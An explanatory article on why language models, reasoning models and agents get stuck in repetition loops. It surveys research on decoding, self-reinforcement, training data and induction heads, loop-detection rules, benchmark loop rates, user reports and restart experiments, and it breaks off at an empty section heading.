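# Endless loops in reasoning models and autonomous agents

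## How base models fall into repeating text

A large language model is in a loop when it keeps returning to the same text, idea or action without making progress. Loops appeared in the first language models that could write fluent paragraphs. They are now a practical problem in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and in autonomous agents, which carry out tasks on a computer through other programs. A looping run often ends only when it reaches its limit on text or steps.

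*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, got stuck on a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. In the problem, the letters A to L are paired into six two-letter words. The letters within each word are sorted alphabetically, and then the words are listed alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then repeatedly derived that each word is a sorted pair. When it reached the pairs that contain G, it began repeating the same statement about sorting and never moved on. The repeated derivation is a semantic loop, in which a model repeats an idea or a mistake in different words. The ending is a verbatim loop, in which it repeats the same words or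 digits exactly.

An agent in a loop repeats actions. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent runs the test and gets an error about a missing file. It runs the test again and gets the same error. Forty runs later the file is still missing, and with each run the agent writes that it will now check whether the problem persists.

Base models, the simplest kind of language model, repeated text verbatim in loops years before reasoning models existed, and much of the later work draws on studies of that repetition.

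### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the tokens that actually came next in a large collection of text. A base model has had only this training, called next-token prediction. To generate text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result. Each generated token becomes part of the context for later tokens, and nothing in the procedure checks the text for repeats.

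The rule for picking is the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several candidate texts and extends those with the highest overall probability. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has reshaped them. If uᵢ is the raw score that the network gives to token i, and t is the temperature, the probability of token i is

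pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is why greedy decoding counts as temperature 0. Entropy, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures how uncertain the distribution is. A value near zero means one token is almost certain. In this example, entropy falls from 1.20 bits at temperature 1 to 0.64 bits at temperature 0.5.

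A chain of thought is the working that a model writes before its answer, and a reasoning model is trained to write a long one. The training may use distillation, which trains a student model on text written by a teacher model, or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a program scores them, and training shifts the model towards the attempts with high scores. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command, search the web or edit a file. The harness is the program around the agent. It calls the model, runs the tools, returns the results and controls when the run ends.

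### The most probable text is repetitive

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured how often a base model gets stuck repeating itself under different decoding methods. They gave GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) the openings of web documents that were not in its training data and had it continue each one for up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as stuck if it ended with a phrase of length two or more repeated at least three times. Greedy decoding got stuck in almost three out of four passages.

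| Text | Perplexity | Passages stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Sampling from all tokens, temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Perplexity expresses how predictable a text is for the model. A value of 12 means that the model was, on average, about as unsure of the next token as if it had to choose evenly among twelve. Greedy text, at 1.50, holds almost no surprises. (The lower loop rate of beam search flatters the method, since wider beams tend to produce shorter passages.)

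The model assigns human writing a much lower probability than the output of beam search. This suggests that the search isn't failing to find better continuations, because the repetitive text is among the continuations the model rates most probable. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice, Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that the cause lies in human language: people avoid stating the obvious, so ordinary prose keeps moving to less likely and more informative words. If they are right, a larger model with the same word-by-word training would not solve the problem.

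The conjecture gives a reason why the most probable text is bland, but it is less clear why bland text should repeat. Another of their observations helps explain this: the probability of a phrase rose with each repetition, which creates a feedback loop. They found this for the vast majority of phrases they tried, of any length, including randomly sampled ones.

Sampling at random from all tokens at temperature 1 produced text that looped no more than human writing, but it often drifted into nonsense, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together create a real chance of picking a bad one. As a compromise, Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. With a share of 0.95, the loop rate was 0.36% and the perplexity was 13.13, both close to human writing.

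### What one repetition does to the next

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the feedback in *Learning to Break the Loop*. Their model was a 16-layer Transformer, the standard network design for language models, with 750 million parameters. They trained it on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. Only about 0.02% of the sentences there repeat the sentence before them, so the model had almost no sentence-level loops to imitate.

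Xu and colleagues pasted 100 further copies of a sentence into the context, rather than waiting for the model to loop by itself, and recorded the probability the model gave each token in each copy. For the sentence "I love oranges", this means comparing the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They tracked the average token probability, the share of tokens whose probability had risen since the original sentence, and the share whose probability had risen and that were now the model's top choice, which greedy decoding would write. They ran the test on 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

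A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens in all three sets. With further copies, every measure rose and then levelled off. The rise was faster for real sentences, which start from a higher probability than random strings. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect.

Greedy decoding gets caught in loops because it writes high-probability sentences, which reinforce themselves most strongly. Once the model has written such a sentence, it is more likely to write it again, and each repetition raises the probability further. Sampling makes loops less likely because it writes less probable sentences to begin with and sometimes chooses a token other than the most probable one.

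Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the effect by fine-tuning the model on artificial texts that each consist of one repeated sentence. The loss pushed the token probabilities in each copy down to half of those in the previous copy. This reversed the sentence-level effect, but much of the shorter repetition remained. In greedy continuations on Wikitext-103, the share of duplicate sentences fell from 14.50% to 2.85%. The share of duplicate 4-grams (runs of four words) fell from 44.20% to 22.00%, still about twenty times the 1.10% in human text. They suspected that models raise the probability of a repeated token for deeper reasons in the network or in language, and left that question for later work.

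### The training objective

An earlier paper, *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019), attributes repetition to the training objective. Standard training maximises the likelihood of the text collection by raising the probability of each true next token. Welleck and colleagues see two flaws in this. First, the objective depends on the whole distribution and puts little weight on which token ranks first, although greedy decoding uses only that token. Second, it scores one token at a time in human-written contexts, so it doesn't correct the small errors that accumulate once the model continues its own text.

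They first tested a Transformer of the same design, also trained on Wikitext-103. In its greedy continuations of 100 tokens, 44.2% of the 4-grams were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. The model tended towards repetition even when its context was entirely human text. Its top prediction appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next word.

Unlikelihood training reduces repetition by adding a penalty of −log(1 − p(c)) for every unwanted token c, so the loss grows as the model gives that token more probability. One version penalizes tokens that are part of a repeated sequence in the model's own continuations. After 1,500 updates with this version, the share of duplicate 4-grams under greedy decoding fell from 44.2% to 13.7%, while perplexity on real text changed only from 25.64 to 25.42. Two models with nearly the same perplexity can therefore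 differ greatly in how much they repeat themselves.

This shows that the objective fails to prevent loops, but not that it causes them, since a penalty on repeats should reduce repeats whatever their cause. The penalty may also leave an underlying tendency to repeat in place. When Xu and colleagues ran their repeated-sentence test on models with unlikelihood training, the probabilities still rose with almost every copy.

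### Repetition in the training data

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in the training text, since people often repeat words for good reasons. They took five text collections, sorted the passages in each by how many duplicate word pairs they contained, split them into six equal portions and trained a GPT-2 model on each portion. Models trained on more repetitive portions repeated themselves more under greedy decoding, and the models amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold.

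Other factors could explain this correlation, so the researchers also intervened in training. Their method, repetition dropout, randomly hides repeated word sequences from attention, the part of a Transformer that draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one. The model then has to predict what follows without relying on those repetitions. On Wikitext-103, hiding 60% of the repeated sequences reduced the share of duplicate 4-grams in greedily decoded text from 32.64% to 2.14%. Hiding an equal number of randomly chosen tokens reduced it only to 22.66%. Results on legal texts and web pages were similar. These models were still trained by maximum likelihood, which is evidence that this objective alone does not explain the repetition.

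Li and colleagues also argue that rival remedies work because they happen to suppress repeated words. Fu and colleagues (2021) had blamed repetition on "high-inflow" words, which very many other words lead into, and reduced it by merging pairs of them. Merging only the pairs that repeat, 8.1% of the words, worked as well as merging all of them (27.12% duplicate 4-grams against 28.35%), while merging a random selection of the same size did not help. The evidence is weaker for ScaleGrad, a training method that penalises every word already in the context and cuts duplicate 4-grams from 32.64% to 4.44%. Penalising only repeated words lowers the figure to 6.94%, but penalising a random selection of the same size still lowers it to 10.94%, so most of the improvement does not depend on targeting repeats.

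A model can learn to repeat because reusing earlier words helps it predict text. For example, an article on generals keeps using the word "generals", so a model that reuses the word predicts the article better. Li and colleagues sorted 300 repetitions from Wikitext-103 by hand. Almost half were grammatical, such as articles and conjunctions. About a quarter were words tied to the subject of the passage, and the model predicted these noticeably worse when it couldn't see the earlier occurrence. Repetition dropout removed some of this benefit, raising perplexity from 21.98 to 28.26.

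Training data doesn't fully explain this behavior, though. The Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used contains almost no sentences that directly repeat the one before, and nobody trains a model on repeated strings of random tokens, yet both kinds of repetition reinforced themselves in their test. Models must somehow generalize from useful repetition of single words to useless repetition of any sequence.

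### Attention heads that copy

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a part of the network that could do this. A Transformer's attention consists of many units called heads. An induction head continues patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A has now appeared again, the head raises the probability of B. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which marks each position with information about the token before it. The induction head finds a position whose mark matches the current token and raises the probability of the token there. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat", then each remaining word of the sentence in turn.

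The rule applies whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens, and Xu and colleagues found self-reinforcement in nearly the same situation. Such a head would explain why any string can loop. It also suggests why each repetition might make the next more likely, since each copy adds one more place in the text where B follows A.

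Olsson and colleagues, however, were studying in-context learning, the tendency of models to predict tokens late in a text better than early ones, rather than loops. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models showed that these heads cause most of the effect, but the evidence for large models is mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a causal test in larger networks. With their induction heads switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance at predicting artificial sequences from context, and a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

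Studies of repetition itself give more mixed evidence about the role of induction heads. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that induction heads and the neurons linked to repetition peaked in the same layers of Gemma-2B but did not align strongly in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports a theory by Wang and colleagues (2025) that induction heads come to dominate the output and suppress the contributions of other heads. The survey also describes a separate mechanism that emerges very early in training and uses no dedicated copying circuit. Attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks, and the loop continues even without a repeated passage in the prompt. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) likewise argues that distinct mechanisms sustain repetition. Two loops that look identical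 may therefore have different causes, and a remedy for one could fail on the other.

The explanations based on training data and on copying heads can both be true. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determines whether induction heads form at all. If so, the data lead the model to learn copying, and the heads do the copying. The question is still open, according to the paper, because causal experiments require training new models and so cover only a few models and a single training recipe, while no broad set of independently trained models had been measured in the same way.

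### Why the problem faded and came back

By 2023 loops had become rare in everyday chatbot use, partly because models were larger. Li and colleagues compared OPT models under greedy decoding and found that repetition dropped sharply as model size increased to 6.7 billion parameters. Beyond that, further increases in size helped less, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot.

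Instruction tuning, which trains a base model further on pairs of requests and good responses, reduced repetition more, apparently because of the text it uses rather than the request-and-response format. When Li and colleagues tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on Alpaca, an instruction set with little repetition, duplicate 4-grams in its output fell from 38.52% to 8.93%. When they instead used an instruction set built from the more repetitive Wikitext-103, the figure was 36.80%, only slightly lower than with no tuning.

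More capable models may still have the tendency to repeat, even though they show it less often. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) treats repetition as one of several behaviours a model falls back on when it is uncertain. The paper compares models of the same family and finds that with more training text, more parameters or instruction tuning, the fallback shifts from repetition to other degenerate text and then to hallucination, meaning fluent but false statements. Within a single output, even the best models tested shifted from hallucination back towards repetition as uncertainty grew. Random sampling reduced repetition but increased hallucinations, which are harder to detect.

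Severe looping returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues found little looping in several instruction-tuned models, but report that OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers to AIME problems under greedy decoding. Most providers of reasoning models now advise users to keep the temperature high enough to avoid loops. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found loops of digits in models at every stage of training, but loops of repeated statements mostly in reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues again suspect the training text, because chains of thought are full of backtracking and rechecking, which return the model to something it has already written.

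## Recognising and counting loops in a chain of thought

A reader can usually spot a verbatim loop in a trace (the text of one chain of thought) immediately. But measuring how often a model loops requires checking thousands of traces, so researchers use a program that applies a fixed rule. The loop rate is the share of responses that meet the rule. Changing the rule can raise the loop rate more than tenfold for the same responses.

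### Three rules

Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times, consecutively or not. A sentence shorter than 30 tokens can meet the rule because the sequences can overlap. If a model keeps repeating a five-token sentence, six copies make up 30 tokens, so 25 copies in a row contain the same 30-token sequence 20 times, starting at each of the first 20 copies. A 300-token paragraph has to appear about 20 times, which takes about 6,000 tokens.

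*Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026 by Liquid AI, a developer of small language models, describes a method for training loops out of a model. It finds loops with a much looser rule, which requires a section of text to repeat at least four times, over at least 60 characters (about the length of a short sentence). Liquid AI needs the exact token where each loop begins, and according to the post these thresholds help avoid both false alarms and missed loops. Before the training, Liquid AI found loops in 10.2% of the responses of an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B to hard mathematics and coding prompts. Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, looped in 22.9% of its responses to reasoning prompts under greedy decoding.

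*Circular Reasoning* introduces LoopBench, a set of problems that tend to cause loops, and counts two kinds of loop separately. A numerical loop repeats a string of digits. A response counts as one when the length of the repeating string in tokens, multiplied by the number of times it appears in a row, is greater than 500. In one example, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had to divide 1 by 193 to 250 decimal places. It worked through 192 steps of long division and correctly noted that the remainder had returned to 1, the point at which the decimals start over. Then, while writing out the result, it began repeating a much shorter string of digits and never stopped.

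In a statement loop, a model repeats one or more whole sentences more than a set number of times. Qwen3-32B did this on a puzzle about who is lying and who is telling the truth. It found two valid solutions, reasoned that such a puzzle should have only one, and concluded that it had made a mistake. It then wrote that it would try another approach, but reached the same two solutions and repeated the same sentences.

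### What a loose rule counts

Pipis and colleagues checked how much their results depend on the rule by applying several versions of it to the same greedy responses. Their models include four R1-Distill-Qwen models, which are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on text from its reasoning model R1. They also include two OpenThinker3 models, which learned from text written by their teacher, QwQ-32B.

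| Model | 10 tokens, 10 times | 10 tokens, 20 times | 10 tokens, 40 times | 30 tokens, 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 89% | 80% | 77% | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64% | 47% | 41% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 84% | 59% | 38% | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72% | 37% | 16% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 49% | 16% | 6% | 4% |

If ten repetitions of a ten-token sequence are enough to count as a loop, the share of QwQ-32B responses counted as looping rises from 4% to 49%. The researchers read responses that met this looser rule but not their own, and nearly all were false positives. Some reused an expression such as (33/(2√14))y while working through an equation that contained it.

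The loose rule also shrinks the differences between models. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops more than seven times as often as its teacher under the strict rule, but less than twice as often under the loosest one. Longer solutions have more chances to reuse an expression, so the loose rule probably measures length as well as looping.

Making the rule stricter matters less for most models. Changing the sequence length to 20 or 40 tokens moves the rates by at most four percentage points. Requiring 60 repetitions instead of 20 lowers the rate for OpenThinker3-1.5B only from 30% to 27%, but it lowers the rate for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 37% to 22%. Part of this drop may come from the limit of 30,000 tokens per response. A passage longer than 500 tokens cannot appear 60 times within that limit, and if the loop starts late, the passage must be even shorter. For the same reason, the standard rule misses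 a cycle of more than 1,500 tokens unless some phrase also recurs within the cycle.

### Loops and long reasoning

A chain of thought can be very long without looping. Checking a result, restating the problem or trying a second method can all be useful, and a hard problem may need many such steps. Pipis and colleagues therefore measured length separately from looping. At higher temperatures the loops largely disappeared, yet the OpenThinker3 models still wrote considerably longer responses than QwQ-32B. A response that runs out of tokens may have been looping or just slow, and the token count alone isn't enough to determine which.

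Semantic loops are harder to distinguish from long reasoning because the wording keeps changing. OpenThinker3-1.5B produced one on another AIME problem, which asks how many eight-digit numbers use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly worked out that the four digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, and so must the four in the even positions. It then chose a value for the last digit, which is in an even position, but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18, which led to a contradiction. The model restarted the analysis several times, making the same mistake and reaching the same contradiction each time. Each round looks like a reasonable attempt on its own, and an exact-match rule detects the loop only if enough of the wording recurs.

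*Circular Reasoning* offers a way to see such loops. The researchers averaged the activity of the model's final layer over each sentence to get one vector, sorted the sentences of a trace into 200 groups with similar vectors, and tracked the order in which the groups appeared. In traces that ended in statement loops, the model began cycling through the same few groups while its sentences still differed in wording. The researchers applied this method to traces they already knew contained loops, so it has not produced a rate for semantic loops in general. A careful proof that goes through many similar cases might also return to the same groups, so a person would still have to judge whether each return added anything. Published loop rates therefore mostly measure verbatim loops and leave out traces that repeat one idea in different words until the budget runs out.

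### Rates on competition mathematics

The most detailed looping rates come from Pipis and colleagues, who gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. Each model answered each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They did not use a repetition penalty, a decoding setting that lowers the scores of tokens already in the text and can hide a tendency to loop.

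All nine models looped under greedy decoding. Besides the six in the table, R1-Distill-Llama-8B looped in 54% of its responses, Phi-4-reasoning in 43% and Phi-4-reasoning-plus in 45%. These percentages are less precise than they look, because each rests mainly on 60 problems and the twenty greedy answers to each problem are far from independent. Under greedy decoding, repeated responses to a problem diverge only because of small differences in computation. When the researchers had QwQ-32B continue one trace greedily five times, they got two distinct continuations.

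Within each group, larger models looped less. The rate for R1-Distill-Qwen fell from 76% at 1.5 billion parameters to 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. More surprisingly, OpenThinker3-1.5B had a rate of 30%, while its teacher had a rate of 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's text perfectly would loop about as rarely as the teacher. Pipis and colleagues take the gap as a sign that loops come from errors in learning, but this explanation needs evidence about how loops start. The same two patterns appeared on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

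Models may also loop more on harder problems. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of those to easy ones. The researchers took the five easiest and five hardest problems from each of the four 15-problem papers, giving 20 easy and 20 hard problems for each model. They ranked the problems by the model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, where loops are much rarer. This is a sensible precaution, since looping prevents correct answers and could otherwise make a problem look hard.

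The two Phi-4 models, by contrast, looped more on easy problems. Many of their loops began after they had found the answer, when they prepared to present it and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." The researchers' preliminary explanation is that the models solved easy problems more often, so they reached this stage more often. A loop rate isn't a failure rate, because some looping responses already contain the right answer.

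### LoopBench

LoopBench has 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks involve long arithmetic: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, finding a path through a grid and logic puzzles about what each person knows. *Circular Reasoning* chose these tasks after observing that they cause loops, and used GPT-5 to write the problems. Each problem is meant to need a long derivation, typically over 100 steps.

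In the paper, open models ran at three temperatures, always with a mild repetition penalty of 1.1. Commercial models ran at their makers' default settings. The table gives results for selected reasoning models, with the open models at temperature 0.6 and the commercial services in their reasoning mode.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.14% | 44.86% | 62.00% |
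| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.14% | 37.14% | 56.29% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.00% | 36.00% | 50.00% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 27.81% | 13.43% | 41.24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.86% | 10.43% | 29.29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.99% | 5.43% | 27.41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.43% | 4.29% | 30.72% |
| QwQ-32B | 24.29% | 5.77% | 30.06% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 13.71% | 8.72% | 22.43% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9.14% | 6.29% | 15.43% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (service) | 18.57% | 4.86% | 23.43% |
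| Doubao-Seed-1.6 (service) | 15.00% | 1.14% | 16.14% |
| Qwen-Plus (service) | 14.00% | 1.14% | 15.14% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner (service) | 11.00% | 1.28% | 12.28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (service) | 5.00% | 0.29% | 5.29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (service) | 4.43% | 0.29% | 4.71% |

The commercial services rarely produced statement loops, and most of their loops were numerical. Companies don't disclose everything that happens between a request and a response, so the low rates may reflect better models, different decoding settings or filters that cut off repetition. These rates don't apply to the newer models that have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

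*Circular Reasoning* reports no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the AIME results. Counting the two kinds of loop separately removes much of the conflict. In the Qwen3 models, statement loops fall from 10.43% to 4.29% between 8 and 32 billion parameters, while numerical loops rise from 18.86% to 26.43%, so the total hardly changes. Statement loops also fall with size in the R1-Distill-Qwen models. AIME problems rarely call for hundreds of decimals, so the rates there would mostly reflect statement loops. Distillation doesn't always lead to heavy looping. R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is distilled but has the lowest rate of any open reasoning model in the test.

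### What the LoopBench instruction adds

LoopBench is a stress test, and a model can loop much less often on other benchmarks. At temperature 0.6, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of LoopBench but only 6.67% of the AIME 2025 problems and 7.50% of a 200-question sample from SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions. In reasoning mode, most of the commercial services never looped on the AIME problems or the SuperGPQA sample.

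Part of the difference may come from the system instruction that precedes every LoopBench problem. It tells the model to be "meticulous, conscientious, and by-the-book" and to present every step with all intermediate quantities, which rules out sensible shortcuts. One problem asks for the moves to transfer a tower of 20 disks, and there are at least 1,048,575 of them. The problem allows a clear description of the pattern instead of a full list, but a model that follows the system instruction literally has to start a list it can't finish. Even in a shorter problem, the model must write hundreds of steps that differ only in a few numbers. The experiments on base models showed that repeated wording makes further repetition more likely, so the instruction may create the conditions for a loop.

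The researchers used the instruction on every LoopBench problem, so their results can't separate its effect from that of the tasks. Running the same problems without the instruction would separate the two. Until someone does that, the LoopBench rates are better suited to comparing models than to estimating how often a model loops in ordinary use.

The rule for numerical loops also has a flaw. *Circular Reasoning* sets the threshold at 500 because, it states, no problem requires more than 500 digits, but one of its sample problems asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. If a model writes each digit as one token, the rule would count this correct answer as a loop. It is unclear how many other problems have this defect, but the defect could affect only the rates for numerical loops.

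Rates from different studies are also hard to compare, even when the model and the problems are nearly the same. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped in 37% of its greedy responses to AIME problems in the study by Pipis and colleagues. In *Circular Reasoning*, it looped on 10% of the AIME 2025 problems at temperature 0.1, which is close to greedy. The second study used a different rule for identifying loops, added a repetition penalty and left out the 2024 problems. It also had only 30 AIME problems, so each one accounts for 3.33 percentage points. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

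### Reports from users

The best-documented case outside the laboratory involves Google's Gemini chatbot. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* records that between June and early August 2025, users reported sessions in which Gemini repeatedly insulted itself while attempting a task. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* (2025) describes one that began with a coding problem. Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet and the universe, continued to "all possible and impossible universes", and then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times. The growing list is a semantic loop, and the repeated sentence is a verbatim loop. The two types occur in the same order in the AIME trace about sorted letters.

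Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* (2025) reported that on 7 August 2025 Logan Kilpatrick, who led the product team for Google's AI Studio, called Gemini's behaviour an "annoying infinite looping bug" and wrote that the company was working on a fix. His post did not explain the cause. Google treated the repetition as the fault, although the despairing tone drew most of the attention.

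Two undated posts on OpenAI's developer forum describe loops in the company's models. In *Model endless repeating the same statement*, a user of the open model gpt-oss-120b reports that its reasoning sometimes got stuck and used up many paid tokens. Sometimes the model then gave no answer, and at other times it nearly got stuck but recovered and answered normally. The user saw the problem with three hosting companies, so a fault at any one of them is an unlikely explanation.

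The other post, lmccall's *What gets a reasoning model stuck on one result?*, describes a user asking GPT-5.4-mini to recommend a tool for drawing dependency graphs, which show how the parts of a program rely on one another. The model's first choice was a tool called Repotoire, and it wrote that name about forty times, each time with a slightly different remark, such as that it had already used this one, that it should skip the duplicate, or that it would now reset. It eventually named a second tool but returned to Repotoire under the next heading. The loop is obvious to a reader, but it would not be counted under the rule that Pipis and colleagues use, because no 30-token sequence appears 20 times in the answer.

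Such posts show that users of widely used models also encounter loops, and what those loops look like. They can't show how often loops occur, because people post the strange conversations and nobody counts the ordinary ones.

### Advice from developers

Developers' instructions are indirect evidence that they have seen the problem too. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for the R1 models to prevent "endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". Qwen's *QwQ 32B* recommends a temperature of 0.6 instead of greedy decoding for QwQ-32B, for the same reason. These models date from early 2025.

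Advice for the models of 2026 still addresses repetition. The hosting company Doubleword's page on the largest of the Qwen3.5 models listed here, *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, suggests a presence penalty of up to 2 to reduce endless repetitions. This setting subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared. Doubleword uses 1.5 by default and warns that higher values can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse. For the small Qwen3.5-2B in reasoning mode, FriendliAI's *Qwen3.5 Highlights* lists a temperature of 1.0 and a presence penalty of 1.5 for text tasks, but a temperature of 0.6 and no presence penalty for precise coding. The penalty may be absent for coding because code has to reuse the same names and symbols. DeepSeek has also moved to a temperature of 1.0 for its V4 Pro model, according to Together AI's *Prompting DeepSeek R1*.

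This advice comes without loop rates, so readers can't tell from it whether newer models loop less or the settings merely suppress the loops. Few loop rates have been published for the 2026 models. Liquid AI measured 22.9% in Qwen3.5-4B, but with greedy decoding, which the developers advise against. The settings don't always help. In *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user of that model reports trying every possible setting, starting with the recommended one. The most stable combination was a temperature of 0.4 with a repetition penalty of 1.1, but the model still began repeating itself once the context reached about 30,000 tokens.

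## Finding what starts a loop in a chain of thought

Raising the temperature or penalising repeats can make loops rarer, but neither explains why a model that was making progress starts repeating itself at a particular point. One way to investigate is to cut a looping trace just before the loop and have two models continue from the same text. If only one loops, the problem and the earlier text can't be the whole explanation. Pipis and colleagues tried this on two traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B, comparing it with its teacher, QwQ-32B.

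### Restarting two traces before the loop

In the problem about six two-letter words, OpenThinker3-1.5B went over the sorting of the letters many times before moving on. It then repeated several times that the last word is the largest, so the largest word must contain G. Next it turned to the pairs that contain G, but it went back to sorting the letters and stayed in that loop. It never worked out that no two of the letters H to L can form a pair, which the solution depends on. Such a pair would make a word starting with H or a later letter, and that word would come after every word containing G.

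Pipis and colleagues cut the trace where the final loop begins and had each model continue it five times with greedy decoding. Every continuation by the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped. None by the teacher, QwQ-32B, did, although some missed a case and got the wrong count. They then drew 50 continuations of 2,000 tokens from each model at temperature 0.7 and gave GPT-5 a list of the key insights to check for. GPT-5 found at least one insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in 1 of the student's.

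The other trace is from the problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, in which OpenThinker3-1.5B kept reaching the same contradiction. After five more rounds, it got past the contradiction only by making a new mistake: it decided that the digits in the odd and even positions add up to 36 minus the last digit, although these are all eight digits and add up to 36. It then worked through the possible last digits one by one. For a last digit of 2, it needed sets of three remaining digits that add up to 17, and it found all of them: 8 + 6 + 3, 8 + 5 + 4 and 7 + 6 + 4. It then rechecked these sums until it ran out of tokens, although it only had to write down that there are three sets and go on to the next case.

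When the researchers cut this trace at the first contradiction, QwQ-32B, the teacher model, immediately identified the mistake in all five greedy continuations and eventually solved the problem. OpenThinker3-1.5B repeated the contradiction two or three more times, identified the mistake, and later got stuck in a loop much like the original ending. But when they cut the trace at the final loop, QwQ-32B also looped in all five continuations.

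The table shows how many of 50 sampled continuations made progress, as judged by GPT-5.

| Restart point | Sign of progress | Temperature | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problem, final loop | States a key insight | 0.7 | 1 | 34 |
| Word problem, final loop | States a key insight | 1.0 | 8 | 32 |
| Digit problem, first contradiction | Corrects the mistake | 0.7 | 19 | 50 |
| Digit problem, first contradiction | Corrects the mistake | 1.0 | 21 | 48 |
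| Digit problem, final loop | Continues the count correctly | 0.7 | 10 | 34 |
| Digit problem, final loop | Continues the count correctly | 1.0 | 27 | 42 |

The teacher was more likely to take a useful step at every restart point. But it looped at the end of the digit problem, which shows that the earlier text matters too. By then the trace contained several rounds of confused reasoning, and a model that continues confused text may produce more of it. Pipis and colleagues also consider the simpler possibility that the teacher has its own flaws from training. That alone wouldn't explain why the teacher recovered so easily from the earlier restart point on the same problem.

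These are experiments because the researchers held the text fixed and changed only the model. They are small, covering two traces from a single model, and GPT-5 was the only judge in the sampled tests. The teacher is also about twenty times the size of the student. The results show that the student gives too little probability to the useful step, but not how it came to do so.

### How an easy step can win

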